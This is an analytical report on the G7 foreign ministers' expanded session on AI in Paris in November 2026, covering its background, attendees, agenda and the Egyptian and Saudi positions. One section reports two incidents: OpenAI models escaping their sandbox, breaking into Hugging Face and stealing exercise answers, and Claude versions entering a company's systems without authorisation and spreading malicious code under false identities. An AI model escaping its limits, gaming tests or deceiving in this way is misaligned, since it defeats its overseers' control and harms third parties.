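# The G7's expanded session on artificial intelligence in Paris, 9 November 2026

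## How artificial intelligence came onto the G7 foreign ministers' agenda

On 9 November 2026, the first day of a two-day meeting in Paris, the foreign ministers of the G7 held a session on artificial intelligence (AI) with several countries from outside the group. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part in its meetings. The session was closed, and outsiders know of it through press reports of ministers' remarks, the joint declaration that the G7 ministers and the EU's High Representative for foreign affairs issued after the meeting, and readouts, the short public summaries that governments write of their own closed meetings. On the same day, a different group of governments, together with companies, signed the Paris Call, which the Prime Minister of Canada published as *Joint declaration on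 Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

AI was a late addition to the foreign ministers' agenda. It had no session of its own in March, when the ministers held their first formal meeting under France's G7 presidency. Between March and November, other parts of the G7 and the UN Security Council dealt with it.

### The G7, its presidency and its ministers

The G7 dates from 1975, when leaders met at Rambouillet, near Paris, in the aftermath of the first oil crisis. It has no founding treaty and no permanent secretariat. It also has no formal powers, and its members mainly coordinate policy and exchange views, as the Danish newspaper B.T. noted in *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026). A G7 declaration is therefore politically but not legally binding. No parliament ratifies it and no court can enforce it. A government that joins one publicly states its intentions,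 and if it later goes back on them, its partners complain and it loses some credibility. Members settle the wording by consensus, so a single government can keep a phrase out, and the risks a text omits are worth noticing as well as those it includes.

The presidency passes from one member to the next each year. France held it in 2026 and the United States takes over in 2027. The country holding it hosts the meetings, sets the agenda and decides which outsiders to invite. In G7 usage, an invited partner is a country that joins part of a meeting at the presidency's request and does not sign the members' declaration. That part is called an expanded session, sometimes written "G7+".

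G7 leaders meet at a yearly summit, while their ministers meet by portfolio in what officials call tracks. There are tracks for finance ministers and central bank governors, digital ministers, foreign ministers and others. The foreign ministers deal mostly with wars, crises and sanctions. *Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026), from the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs, lists two informal meetings for 2026, on the margins of the Munich Security Conference in February and the UN General Assembly in September, and two formal ones, in March and November. The ministry intended the November meeting to review expert groups' work from that year.

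### March: a programme without AI

The first formal meeting took place on 26 and 27 March at the Abbaye des Vaux-de-Cernay, outside Paris. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, invited his counterparts from India, Brazil, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, arguing that the G7 could not reform global governance or fight cross-border threats alone. Ukraine's foreign minister and the president of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development also attended.

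The programme had six working sessions, none with AI in its title. The four invited countries joined those on global governance, on reconstruction and on "cross-cutting threats and sovereignty", while Barrot discussed Iran, Sudan, Venezuela and other crises with the G7 ministers. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs listed drug trafficking, port security, migration and critical minerals under the session on cross-cutting threats, and its account of the meeting, *Foreign Ministers’ Meeting of G7 Member States at the Abbaye des Vaux-de-Cernay* (2026), does not mention AI. The practice of inviting these countries to discuss shared threats was therefore in place by spring, but the French chair had not yet counted AI among those threats.

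### May: the digital ministers and "secure AI"

At that point AI was the responsibility of the digital ministers, who met in Paris on 29 May. *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2026) lists Brazil, India and Kenya among the invited countries. In their declaration, the G7 digital ministers (2026) set four priorities: secure AI, AI adoption by smaller businesses, the resilience and resource use of the digital sector, and the protection of minors online.

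The declaration deals with risk briefly. The ministers recognised that AI systems "may introduce and be subject to certain risks", and gave design flaws and cybersecurity vulnerabilities as examples. They also recognised that malicious actors may misuse AI, including for cyberattacks and for developing chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. Their response to these risks was to be "pro-innovation". The declaration does not use the term "loss of control", which means a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. This part is headed "Promoting Secure AI", though the UK government's *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026) lists the same theme as "AI safety". Security usually means protection against attackers and misuse, while safety also covers harm that a system causes through its own behaviour. The UK government's *G7 nations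 agree first ever joint approach to protecting children online* (2026) describes the substance as guarding against misuse and vulnerabilities, which is closer to the declaration's heading.

The ministers' practical commitments were modest too. They promised to start discussions on making countries' frameworks for assessing AI risk easier to compare. They also praised the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started during its 2023 presidency. The process centres on a reporting framework under which AI developers voluntarily publish accounts of how they follow an international code of conduct. Nineteen organisations filed reports in the first round in April 2025, and 31 had filed under a revised version of the framework by October 2026.

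### June: Évian and the question of access

The G7 leaders discussed AI on 17 June, the last day of their summit at Évian-les-Bains. The working lunch was titled "Ensuring the safe, rapid and efficient adoption of AI", translated here from the Japanese prime minister's office's *Ｇ７エビアン・サミット* (2026). The Associated Press, in the Winnipeg Free Press' *The Latest* (2026), listed Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the company heads due to attend. The presidents of Egypt and South Korea were among the summit's guests. Leaders and executives discussed regulation, infrastructure and the risks of advanced models, the Swiss trade magazine ICTjournal reported in *Des garde-fous pour les mineurs, un cap pour l’IA* (2026).

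In a joint statement that day, the leaders promised closer cooperation on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026) reports the leaders' view that the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, require financial regulators, banks and technology companies to share information and coordinate. The leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to examine how AI could help or harm the financial sector. They also called for stronger cooperation on cybersecurity.

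Access to the models was the subject closest to ordinary diplomacy. Anthropic launched two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. On 13 June it announced that it was cutting off its users' access to both because the US government, citing security, had required it to keep them from foreigners. Four days later, the G7 and EU leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme under which other countries could get access to advanced American models; iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* also reports this. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that letting citizens and companies use the best models safely was in the common interest.

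Observers disagreed over what the scheme amounted to. B.T., drawing on Reuters, described it as a way of giving other countries access. The French technology site Clubic, in *Face au protectionnisme du G7, la Chine déroule sa vision pour l'IA* (2026), described it as a way of reserving American models for allies. Both descriptions can be right, because the scheme would widen access compared with the ban of 13 June but narrow it compared with an open launch. Clubic contrasted the scheme with an announcement made the same Wednesday by China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, who presented a world organisation for AI cooperation open to all countries. Countries outside the G7 had an interest in both this organisation and the terms of access that the G7 was discussing for its friends.

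### July to September: two incidents and the Security Council

According to Barrot, two events in the summer led France to treat AI as a question of peace and security. He described them in an essay of 30 October in the journal Le Grand Continent, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). Between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI models got around the protections meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a French-American platform on which developers share AI models, and stole the answers to the exercise they were supposed to solve. In the second case, several versions of Anthropic's model Claude entered a company's infrastructure without authorisation and tried to release malicious code under false identities. They were also not supposed to have internet access.

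Barrot concluded that models can act outside the limits their designers set and are therefore a real threat, and added that it would be naive to suppose that governments hear of every incident. The essay is a justification of Barrot's own initiative and should be read as one, but its reasoning explains why a foreign ministry would treat the subject as its own. No state had ordered either intrusion, and no criminal had directed the models. In the first case, an American company's system had broken into a platform with roots in two countries, which is awkward to handle under domestic product rules alone.

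France is a permanent member of the Security Council and held its presidency in September, so it could call a meeting. The Council met on 23 September, alongside the General Assembly, under the theme "Artificial Intelligence and International Security". The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) lists the planned speakers in order: the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, then Altman in person, then Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face by video. Hugging Face was the company that OpenAI's models had broken into.

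The fullest account of the proposals is in *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), from the Chinese state agency Xinhua. Bengio, co-chair of the UN's independent scientific panel on AI according to Xinhua and vice-chair according to the Brussels paper, named three threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of control. He asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system. He also called for licensing of frontier AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Altman told the Council that companies should not build systems unless they can give strong evidence that the systems can be aligned, monitored and kept safe. He also wanted fast incident reporting and common standards for measuring capabilities. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements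 that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for evaluation and verification systems so that states could assess frontier models.

Although Bengio is a critic of the AI companies, he agreed on some points with the people who run them. He and Altman both wanted incident reporting across borders, and he and Amodei both warned of loss of control. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* also lists escape from human control as a worry, along with biological weapons and concentrated power. Reuters, in BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), added the warning that AI systems might soon improve themselves. Licensing goes much further than incident reporting, because it lets a government forbid a model rather than only learn that something has gone wrong.

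On 22 September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, spoke with G7 counterparts about a Canadian idea for an international "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before their release, The Canadian Press reported in *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney had suggested the week before that such a body could resemble the Financial Stability Board, through which finance ministries, central banks and regulators coordinate oversight of the global financial system.

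### October: the statement on frontier AI security

Two G7 tracks took up AI again in October. Finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok on 15 October. The next day, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced that the G7 intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks in finance. Officials had not set a date, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

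The digital ministers met online on 20 October, and the French presidency issued a chair's statement on the security of frontier AI models. A chair's statement carries less weight than a declaration because it is the presidency's own account of the discussion, and the other members do not sign it. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published the results of the meeting on 21 October. Japanese editor Kanehiro Akinai's report, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (春夏冬, 2026), is based on a provisional Japanese translation of the statement. English wording taken from the report is therefore a translation of a translation, and its substance is more reliable than its exact words.

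The presidency sorted the risks into two groups. The first covers risks from the models themselves, namely cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control. The second is misuse by malicious actors, in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. The second group repeats the May declaration almost word for word, but loss of control did not appear in that declaration. The July break-in and the Security Council meeting took place between the two texts and very likely had some influence, though Akinai does not report that the presidency cited either one.

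The ministers discussed what providers of frontier models could do to identify, assess and reduce risk at every stage of development, including before a model goes on the market. The presidency also recorded a need for G7 members to coordinate how they understand risks and incidents and share information about them. This was close to what Bengio and Altman had asked for in New York, but it covered far fewer countries. The presidency wanted to build on existing bodies and frameworks, including the international standards organisations, the OECD's working party on AI governance and the Hiroshima reporting framework. Akinai points out that this suits Japan, which can contribute a framework it already runs and need not fight over the design of a new institution.

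One proposal went further. Members considered a dedicated high-level group that would help the different G7 tracks work together, including when something serious and fast-moving happens with a frontier model. The presidency recorded this as one option among several, and the ministers did not decide to create it. A footnote shows why they might want it. It lists four existing channels:

| Existing G7 channel | Where it sits |
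| --- | --- |
| Digital and technology working group | Digital ministers |
| Cybersecurity working group | National cybersecurity agencies |
| Cyber expert group | Finance track |
| Ise-Shima cyber group | Foreign ministers' track |

An incident like the one in July could concern all four at once. The foreign ministers had not dealt with AI under its own heading in March, but they already had a cyber group that could bring the subject to them.

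Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined the 20 October meeting as invited countries, but only for its other topic, the protection of young people online. The presidency limited the discussion of frontier AI security to G7 members and the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies that does much of the G7's technical work on AI. Less than three weeks later, the foreign ministers discussed AI in an expanded session. France had good reason to include more countries by then. It had called AI risks global in the October statement, and Barrot was describing the Security Council meeting as the first stage of an "irreversible" international effort at regulation, which a voluntary arrangement among seven countries could not take very far.

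### From Marseille to Paris

AI was publicly on the foreign ministers' agenda by 5 November, when South Korea's foreign ministry said it expected the meeting to address AI and developments in the Middle East. The ministry also said its minister, Cho Hyun, would attend at France's invitation.

The ministers met in Paris, but in March the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs had planned the November meeting for Marseille. *FM Cho to attend G7 foreign ministers' meeting in Paris next week* (2026), Yonhap's report of the Korean announcement in The Korea Herald, says in its first sentence that Cho will travel to Paris and in its second that the ministers will meet in Marseille. Yonhap did not explain the discrepancy or a change of city. Reports that place the G7 meeting of 9 and 10 November in Marseille refer to the same event.

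## Who attended the session and what was on its agenda

After the change of city, the meeting would coincide with the Paris Peace Forum, a yearly conference on global problems, according to a Reuters report cited in EconoTimes' *Anita Anand to Lead G7 Talks on Russia’s War on Ukraine* (2026). Paris also hosted other gatherings on Monday 9 November. France, Ukraine and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development held a donors' conference on repairing the shelter over the destroyed Chornobyl reactor. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that the Paris Call came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron organised. A minister, expert or company head in Paris that day may therefore have come for something other than the G7's AI session.

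### An afternoon on the first day

Two guest governments, Saudi Arabia and Egypt, date the session to Monday, 9 November. Saudi Arabia's foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, took part that day, according to a Saudi Press Agency readout in Arab News' *Saudi FM takes part in G7 session on AI* (2026). Egypt's foreign minister, Badr Abdelatty, gave a speech at the session, the newspaper El Watan reported in *عبدالعاطي يشارك في الاجتماع الوزاري لمجموعة السبع* (2026).

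Neither account gives the session's hour, but publication times narrow it down. Shortly before noon, Noovo Info's *Les ministres du G7 réunis en France* (2026) carried a photograph of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, arriving at Le Bourget airport that day. At 1:33 pm the Italian news agency LaPresse reported, in *G7 ministri Esteri a Parigi, Tajani accolto da Barrot* (2026), that the meeting had opened. El Watan posted its account of Abdelatty's speech at 5:56 pm Cairo time (4:56 pm in Paris), so he had spoken by then unless the Egyptian foreign ministry sent out its text early. An afternoon session fits these times best, though the ministers could have started on AI before lunch.

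AI was a secondary topic over the two days. LaPresse put the conflicts in Ukraine and Iran at the centre of the debate, and Agence France-Presse (AFP) expected the Middle East to dominate, as it had in March. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Overcoming global challenges with strong partners*, a preview dated 9 November, lists Ukraine first, then the crises in the Middle East and their effect on shipping routes, then AI. Canada's foreign ministry added Haiti and "hybrid threats", meaning hostile acts short of open war, such as sabotage and cyberattacks. On Tuesday some of the ministers met again to discuss the Middle East, chiefly the Iranian crisis and its effects on security and the economy, according to AFP's report in Noovo Info, *Réunion sur le Proche et Moyen-Orient en marge du G7 en France* (2026).

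The French foreign ministry wanted the ministers to review their work since the March meeting, according to EconoTimes' *Paris G7 Talks Overlap With U.S.-Mediated Ukraine Talks in Abu Dhabi* (2026). That purpose suits Ukraine and Iran, which the ministers discussed in March, better than AI, which had no session then.

### Format, title and chair

Guests could speak in the session, as Abdelatty did, but the declaration published afterwards came from the members alone. The Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers' Meeting in Paris* (2026) opens by listing the seven foreign ministers and the EU's High Representative, who met on 9 and 10 November, but none of the guests. Haberler's *G7 dışişleri bakanları Paris'te yapay zeka yönetişiminde güvenliğin altını çizdi* (2026) summarises the declaration's passage on AI as a warning about malicious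 actors and a call for stronger security in AI governance.

The session's official title is uncertain. The Saudi Press Agency referred to an expanded session "of the G7 and invited partners" on AI, while El Watan referred to the session devoted to AI governance. Both read as descriptions, and their wording would probably be closer if the two governments had copied a title from a shared programme.

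Participants and their national press describe the gathering as a G7 meeting, although some writers call this kind of gathering "G7+". Arab News and El Watan refer simply to the G7, as does the Saudi news site Akhbaar 24 in *وزير الخارجية يشارك في اجتماعات مجموعة G7*. The German Foreign Office called the event a "G7 Foreign Ministers Meeting". The label "G7+" can mislead because it suggests a standing larger group, which does not exist, and because an unrelated organisation of countries affected by conflict is already called the g7+.

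Barrot most likely chaired the session, because France held the presidency and he received the other ministers. However, the day before the meeting, Affaires mondiales Canada announced in *La ministre Anand participera à la réunion des ministres des Affaires étrangères* (2026) that the Canadian foreign minister, Anita Anand, would "animer" (moderate or simply lead) discussions on Haiti, AI and Russia's war against Ukraine. Since the notice gives Anand the same role on three unrelated subjects, it probably means that she would open or steer parts of the debate while Barrot presided. The notice does not specify whether the AI discussion was the expanded session or a talk among members only, and because it was published in advance, it cannot show that she carried out the role.

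Arab News and El Watan do not give the session's length or order of speakers, and they mention no outside experts or company representatives. There is less on record about this session than about September's Security Council meeting, whose planned speakers were public beforehand. Companies signed the Paris Call the same day, but that does not show that any executive attended the foreign ministers' session.

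### Who was in Paris and who was in the session

The German Foreign Office and Arab News name the same five guest countries: Ukraine, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and South Korea. The guest list for the meeting as a whole is therefore solid, but it is still unclear who sat in the AI session, because France could invite different guests to different parts of the programme, as it did in March. The German preview links some of the guests to other subjects, presenting the Ukrainian minister's attendance as a chance to hear Kyiv's perspective on the war and mentioning the Egyptian and Saudi ministers under the Middle East.

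A photograph from 9 November in Boursorama's *Au G7 à Paris, le ton se veut conciliant* (2026) shows Barrot receiving Rubio, Ed Miliband of the United Kingdom, Antonio Tajani of Italy, Mauro Vieira of Brazil, Cho Hyun of South Korea and Prince Faisal at a G7 meeting in Paris. It may well show the AI session, since members and guests appear together on the right day. But the caption does not identify the session, and the ministers could equally have been gathering for something else that Monday.

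Such evidence can easily mislead. AFP described a group photograph from Tuesday's meeting on the Middle East in which Qatar's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Abdulrahman al-Thani, stands between Prince Faisal and Barrot, although Qatar is on neither list of guests.

The table shows separately who was in Paris and who was in the AI session. The joint declaration identifies those who met by country and office, so the table lists Japan's minister, Ukraine's minister and the EU's High Representative by office.

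| Government | Minister | At the Paris meeting? | Placed in the AI session? | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canada | Anita Anand | Yes | Planned to lead discussions on AI; these sources do not confirm it | Affaires mondiales Canada; Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office |
| France | Jean-Noël Barrot | Yes, as host | Not by name | Boursorama |
| Germany | Johann Wadephul | Yes | Not by name | Arab News; Noovo Info |
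| Italy | Antonio Tajani | Yes | Not by name | LaPresse; Boursorama |
| Japan | Foreign minister | Yes | Not by name | Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office |
| United Kingdom | Ed Miliband | Yes | Not by name | Boursorama; Noovo Info |
| United States | Marco Rubio | Yes | Not by name | Boursorama; Noovo Info |
| European Union | High Representative | Yes | Not by name | Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office |
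| Saudi Arabia | Prince Faisal bin Farhan | Yes | **Yes** | Arab News |
| Egypt | Badr Abdelatty | Yes | **Yes, as a speaker** | El Watan |
| Brazil | Mauro Vieira | Yes | Not by these sources | Boursorama; Arab News |
| South Korea | Cho Hyun | Yes | Not by these sources | Boursorama; Arab News |
| Ukraine | Foreign minister | Listed as attending | Not by these sources | German Federal Foreign Office; Arab News |

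The evidence for Saudi Arabia's and Egypt's attendance is direct, but in each case it comes from the minister's own government. Several outlets carried Egypt's account, which can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The Egyptian news site Veto, in *وزير الخارجية يستعرض رؤية مصر لحوكمة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), published nearly the same sentences as El Watan half an hour later, so both were most likely working from one ministry statement and should count as one source. Egypt had not announced the speech when Abdelatty left on the Sunday. Egypt Independent's *FM heads to Paris for G7 Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026) mentions only bilateral meetings and "several high-level events".

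The Saudi wording describes a session of the G7 with its partners, which implies that the G7 members attended as a group. Every minister may not have stayed for all of it, since ministers at such meetings leave for bilateral talks and have a deputy take their seat. There were many side meetings over the two days, including Prince Faisal's with his counterparts from Germany, South Korea, France and Britain.

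The evidence of attendance is strongest for Saudi Arabia and Egypt, followed by South Korea. The Korea Herald's *Top diplomats of S. Korea, France discuss ties, Ukraine war* (2026) reports that Cho met Barrot in Paris to discuss bilateral ties and the war in Ukraine. Cho also met Prince Faisal. Four days before the meeting, Cho's ministry had named AI as an expected subject, so he probably attended the AI session, though this is an inference. For Brazil, there is little evidence beyond Vieira's appearance in Monday's photograph. The evidence is weakest for Ukraine, because the war headed the agenda and gave its minister an obvious reason to be in Paris without attending the AI session.

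According to the German preview, France had also invited the director of the World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency. The preview does not connect the director with AI, and the agency's work is much more relevant to the talks on Sudan and other crises than to a debate on frontier AI.

India, which has a large technology industry and a strong interest in who gets access to frontier models, is missing from both lists. It had been a guest in March, and Egypt had not. Neither the German Foreign Office nor Arab News gives a reason for the change, and it is unknown whether France left India off the November list or India declined. India joined the digital ministers' meetings in both May and October, so France had not excluded it from the G7's work on technology.

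### The three subjects in the Saudi readout

The fullest description of the agenda comes from the Saudi Press Agency, which lists three subjects. This is one guest government's summary, published after the event, so it may leave out subjects that mattered more to others. It attributes no views to anyone, including the prince.

The first topic is what rapid technological advances and frontier AI models mean for the "global strategic environment" and international security. Diplomats use "strategic environment" to mean the balance of power among states and the threats they have to plan for. For frontier models, the questions are who has them and what they allow a state to do to its rivals. The US restrictions on Anthropic's models in June and the break-in at Hugging Face in July had given foreign ministers new reasons to ask. The readout is too general to show whether anyone brought up either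 case.

The next agenda item is international coordination on AI risks. The readout mentions none of the existing proposals, such as the incident-sharing in the October chair's statement or Canada's board for evaluating models. It also refers to "AI-related risks" without separating misuse by people from loss of control, which call for different responses. Governments can share intelligence about attackers to counter misuse, while loss of control calls for tests of the models themselves, which require cooperation from the companies that build them.

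The third subject is how to balance innovation with the safe and responsible development and use of AI. It is the most familiar of the three and is close to the digital ministers' "pro-innovation" approach in May. Few governments have companies that develop frontier models, but every government at the table has citizens and companies that use them. A guest government may want developers held to strict standards and still want fast, cheap access to their models. The readout presents even this balance as a way to protect "global security and stability".

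### Peace and security, or governance

In its preview, the German Foreign Office expected the ministers to discuss AI's effects on "peace and security". The wording echoes the UN Charter, which gives the Security Council primary responsibility for maintaining international peace and security, and follows the position France had taken in New York in September. It presents AI as a possible cause of conflict and therefore a proper subject for foreign ministers, but does not specify who should make the rules. The preview also mentions AI's "opportunities and risks", so Berlin did not see the subject only as a threat.

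Egypt's term, "AI governance", emphasizes rules and institutions, and who helps write the rules. A government that builds no frontier models has good reason to prefer this term, because it gives that government a claim to take part in the debate. Discussion of the strategic balance is mostly about the few countries that have such models. Abdelatty accordingly used his speech to call for international frameworks that would benefit all countries.

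Saudi Arabia's wording is closer to Germany's than to Egypt's. Security comes first and appears again at the end, and the word "governance" is absent from the readout as Arab News published it. The wording differs from the German phrase in its emphasis on innovation.

These differences do not prove that the governments disagreed in the room, because their texts had different purposes. Germany was previewing the meeting, Egypt was publicising its own minister's speech on governance, and Saudi Arabia was summarising the whole discussion. Egypt's description of the session as one about governance is therefore better evidence of what Egypt wanted to talk about than of what France had put on the agenda. The German text, written before the session, and the Saudi text, written after it, both put international security at the centre of the session, so that is the safest description of the subject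 the chair had set.

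## Saudi Arabia and Egypt

Egypt and Saudi Arabia both reported that their foreign ministers attended the AI session. The Egyptian account summarises what Badr Abdelatty told the other ministers. The Saudi account lists the session's subjects but attributes no statement to Prince Faisal bin Farhan, so Egypt's position that day is much better known than Saudi Arabia's.

### Abdelatty's speech

The Egyptian account published by Veto and El Watan is a few paragraphs long and paraphrases Abdelatty's speech without quoting him. His exact words are therefore unknown, and the account probably leaves out some of the speech.

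Abdelatty began with the economy. He called AI a main driver of growth and innovation in health, education, agriculture and public administration, and stressed that it should serve "peoples". The Arabic word is plural, which suggests the populations of many countries rather than the Egyptian public. He had used much of this before. Ahram Online's *AI key to promoting int’l cooperation* (2025) records that he opened an exhibition on AI and data centres, held under his ministry's auspices, on 16 November 2025. The Egyptian Gazette reported that he named the same four sectors there in the same order. This part of the Paris speech was therefore a standard Egyptian text and not a reply to the French agenda.

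Abdelatty then said that Egypt had created a National Council for AI, launched a national strategy and adopted a national AI governance framework for 2026. He added that Egypt wanted to use AI to improve government services and priority sectors, while building partnerships with private companies and supporting research.

Abdelatty then turned to Africa and the Arab world. Egypt had helped to draft the African Union's continental AI strategy, adopted in 2024, and had contributed to Arab initiatives. He wanted African and Arab countries to take an effective part in developing and governing AI, in a way that respects their own priorities and needs. He had taken this position before, too. Digital Watch's *Egypt reaffirms commitment to AI and digital transformation* describes him stressing Egypt's role in the two regions at the Doha Forum, where he met the Digital Cooperation Organization, an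 intergovernmental body based in Riyadh.

Asking to take part in developing AI goes further than asking to use it. A country can benefit from AI by buying a service from an American company, but to develop AI it needs chips, electricity, data and engineers. Abdelatty asked for both, but made no specific demands about either in the published account. The account doesn't mention chips, computing power, the American restrictions of June on Anthropic's models, or the "trusted partners" scheme that G7 leaders discussed at Évian, although a country outside the G7 has an obvious interest in who counts as trusted.

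His main proposal was for international frameworks for AI governance that would let all countries benefit from AI's opportunities. He wanted these to be "balanced" and *shamila*, an Arabic word that can mean either "comprehensive" (covering every kind of AI problem) or "inclusive" (covering every country). The rest of his sentence is about all countries benefiting, which favours "inclusive", but an official translation could well choose "comprehensive".

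Abdelatty praised the UN's work on AI and welcomed two bodies that the General Assembly had set up in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts assess the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. One of them, Yoshua Bengio, addressed the Security Council in September. The dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and others to discuss how to govern AI. Neither body can bind governments. Every UN member can join the dialogue, while a country outside the G7 needs an invitation from the presidency to attend a G7 session.

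The summary of Abdelatty's speech does not discuss risk or military use. The Arabic words for risk, safety and security do not appear in it, even though the German preview and the Saudi readout both put international security at the centre of the session. His welcome for the two UN bodies does not cover military use, because the General Assembly confined both to non-military uses of AI. Abdelatty may have talked about dangers, and the passage may have been cut, but in that case whoever wrote the summary thought growth, institutions and representation worth publishing but not risk.

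AI was also a small part of Abdelatty's visit. Earlier on 9 November, Veto's *غزة وحرب إيران واليمن وأوكرانيا* (2026) reported on interviews he had given in Paris to Le Monde and to France 24's Arabic and English channels. AI is not among the subjects it lists, which are Gaza, Yemen, Libya, Ukraine, relations with the United States, and the Iran war and its effects on shipping, energy and food.

### The council, the strategy and the framework

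The three steps that Abdelatty named are easy to confuse, partly because one of them, the council, produces the other two. The council's full name is now the National Council for Artificial Intelligence, Quantum Computing, and Emerging Technologies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guide to Egypt's National AI Governance Framework* (2026).

In March 2026 the council held its first meeting under a new mandate. The communications minister, Raafat Hindi, announced the decisions, which Cairo Governorate's *Egypt advances AI strategy, digital governance* (2026) reported on 12 March. The council approved an executive plan for the national strategy, with 56 sub-indicators to measure progress. It also activated an open data policy and formed a temporary committee to make data easier to obtain, which Cairo Governorate presented as an opportunity for start-ups. A governance work plan for 2026 includes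 guidelines for the safe use of AI applications aimed at children. In October the G7 digital ministers invited Egypt to join them on only one topic, which was close to this one, and dealt with frontier AI security among themselves.

Egypt's current AI strategy is its second. It runs from 2025 to 2030, and *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator*, a database of national AI policies, lists its targets for 2030:

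- The information and communications technology sector should contribute 7.7% of GDP.
- Egypt should have 30,000 AI experts.
- It should have more than 250 AI start-ups.

The strategy also includes plans for a "National Foundation Model", a large general-purpose model that developers can adapt to particular tasks. The plan gives some substance to Abdelatty's demand that African and Arab countries should help to develop AI, though a national model could be far less capable than the most advanced ones. Egypt has also promoted the strategy abroad. In August 2026 it submitted the text to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, which lists it as *Egypt National AI Strategy, 2nd Edition (2025-2030)* (2026).

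The governance framework is a collection of documents, not a single law. The OECD database's entry, *Guide to Egypt's National AI Governance Framework* (2026), defines it as all of Egypt's AI governance instruments and publications, covering the public and private sectors. The entry calls the approach "sovereign" and "human centric" and presents Egypt as a "regional anchor in responsible AI". Egypt's national contact point added the entry to the database, so this praise is not an OECD assessment.

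The council released the guide to the framework on 14 March 2026, two days after Cairo Governorate's report. On the same day it released national guidelines for trustworthy and responsible AI, a reference for developing, deploying and overseeing AI systems. A second Digital Policy Alert entry, *National Council for Artificial Intelligence, Quantum Computing, and Emerging Technologies* (2026), names the Egyptian Center for Responsible Artificial Intelligence as the guidelines' author. Egypt has also issued guidelines on generative AI, which set out risks, safeguards and advice for particular sectors.

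Guidelines for developers and officials are weaker than a law backed by an enforcement agency, and the strategy's promise of a new regulatory system suggests that the government does not consider them sufficient. Early in 2026, the Egyptian lawyer Farahat judged the country ready to deploy AI in research, but wrote in *Towards responsible use of artificial intelligence in science and research* (2026) that it needed a comprehensive governance framework, a data protection framework and an ethical framework to limit misuse. Farahat was the lead expert on Egypt's readiness assessment. The guide and the guidelines meet some of these needs. They were less than eight months old when Abdelatty cited the framework in Paris, too short a time to judge how well it works.

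The foreign ministers had gathered to discuss frontier models, and Abdelatty most likely described all this to them to support Egypt's case for a say in international rules. A government has a better case if it has already written some rules of its own, and Egypt has a council, two strategies and a set of guidelines. This is an inference from the order of the speech, which goes from Egypt's institutions to its regional role and then to international frameworks.

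### Sisi at Évian

Before Abdelatty, President Abdel Fattah El-Sisi had spoken about AI at the G7 that year, in the leaders' AI session at Évian on 17 June. The Egyptian Presidency's *President El-Sisi Attends Session on AI Safe and Effective Deployment* (2026) gives his remarks only in the last of its roughly five paragraphs. The others summarise what "participating leaders and corporate executives" said, without naming anyone.

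Sisi's part is short. He stressed the importance of stronger AI governance, described the technology's development as natural and ongoing, and said humanity was still at an early stage with it. He also called for action to address and avert the risks. The English version has "urgent necessity" here, while the Arabic version, in Veto's *السيسي يشارك في جلسة* (2026), has "necessity" without "urgent". The Arabic also describes the early stage more vividly, with humanity still crawling. Sisi therefore sounds slightly more alarmed and slightly more bureaucratic in English than in Arabic.

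According to the Presidency's account, participants warned of security, social, ethical and informational risks, which they considered greater because no international governance of AI exists. The account links this absence to a loss of state sovereignty and to wider gaps between social classes and between developed and developing countries. It also says participants agreed that every country needs a clear roadmap and a legal framework for AI.

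An Egyptian spokesman chose which points to publish, so this is not a neutral record of the lunch. Nor can all the points be attributed to Sisi, since it is impossible to tell which leader or executive raised each one. The selection probably shows what Egypt most wanted to hear at Évian. Sovereignty and the gap between rich and poor countries are familiar Egyptian concerns, and Abdelatty returned to the second in November when he called for frameworks that benefit all countries.

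Egypt took the same position on governance on both occasions but treated risk differently. Sisi asked for AI's risks to be averted, while the published version of Abdelatty's speech has no such passage. The omission is odd because the break-in at Hugging Face and the Security Council meeting happened between the two occasions. The account of the Paris speech gives no sign that those events changed Egypt's public position on AI. The difference may also be due to the topics of the sessions, since the leaders' session had safety in its title and Egypt understood the ministers' session to be about governance.

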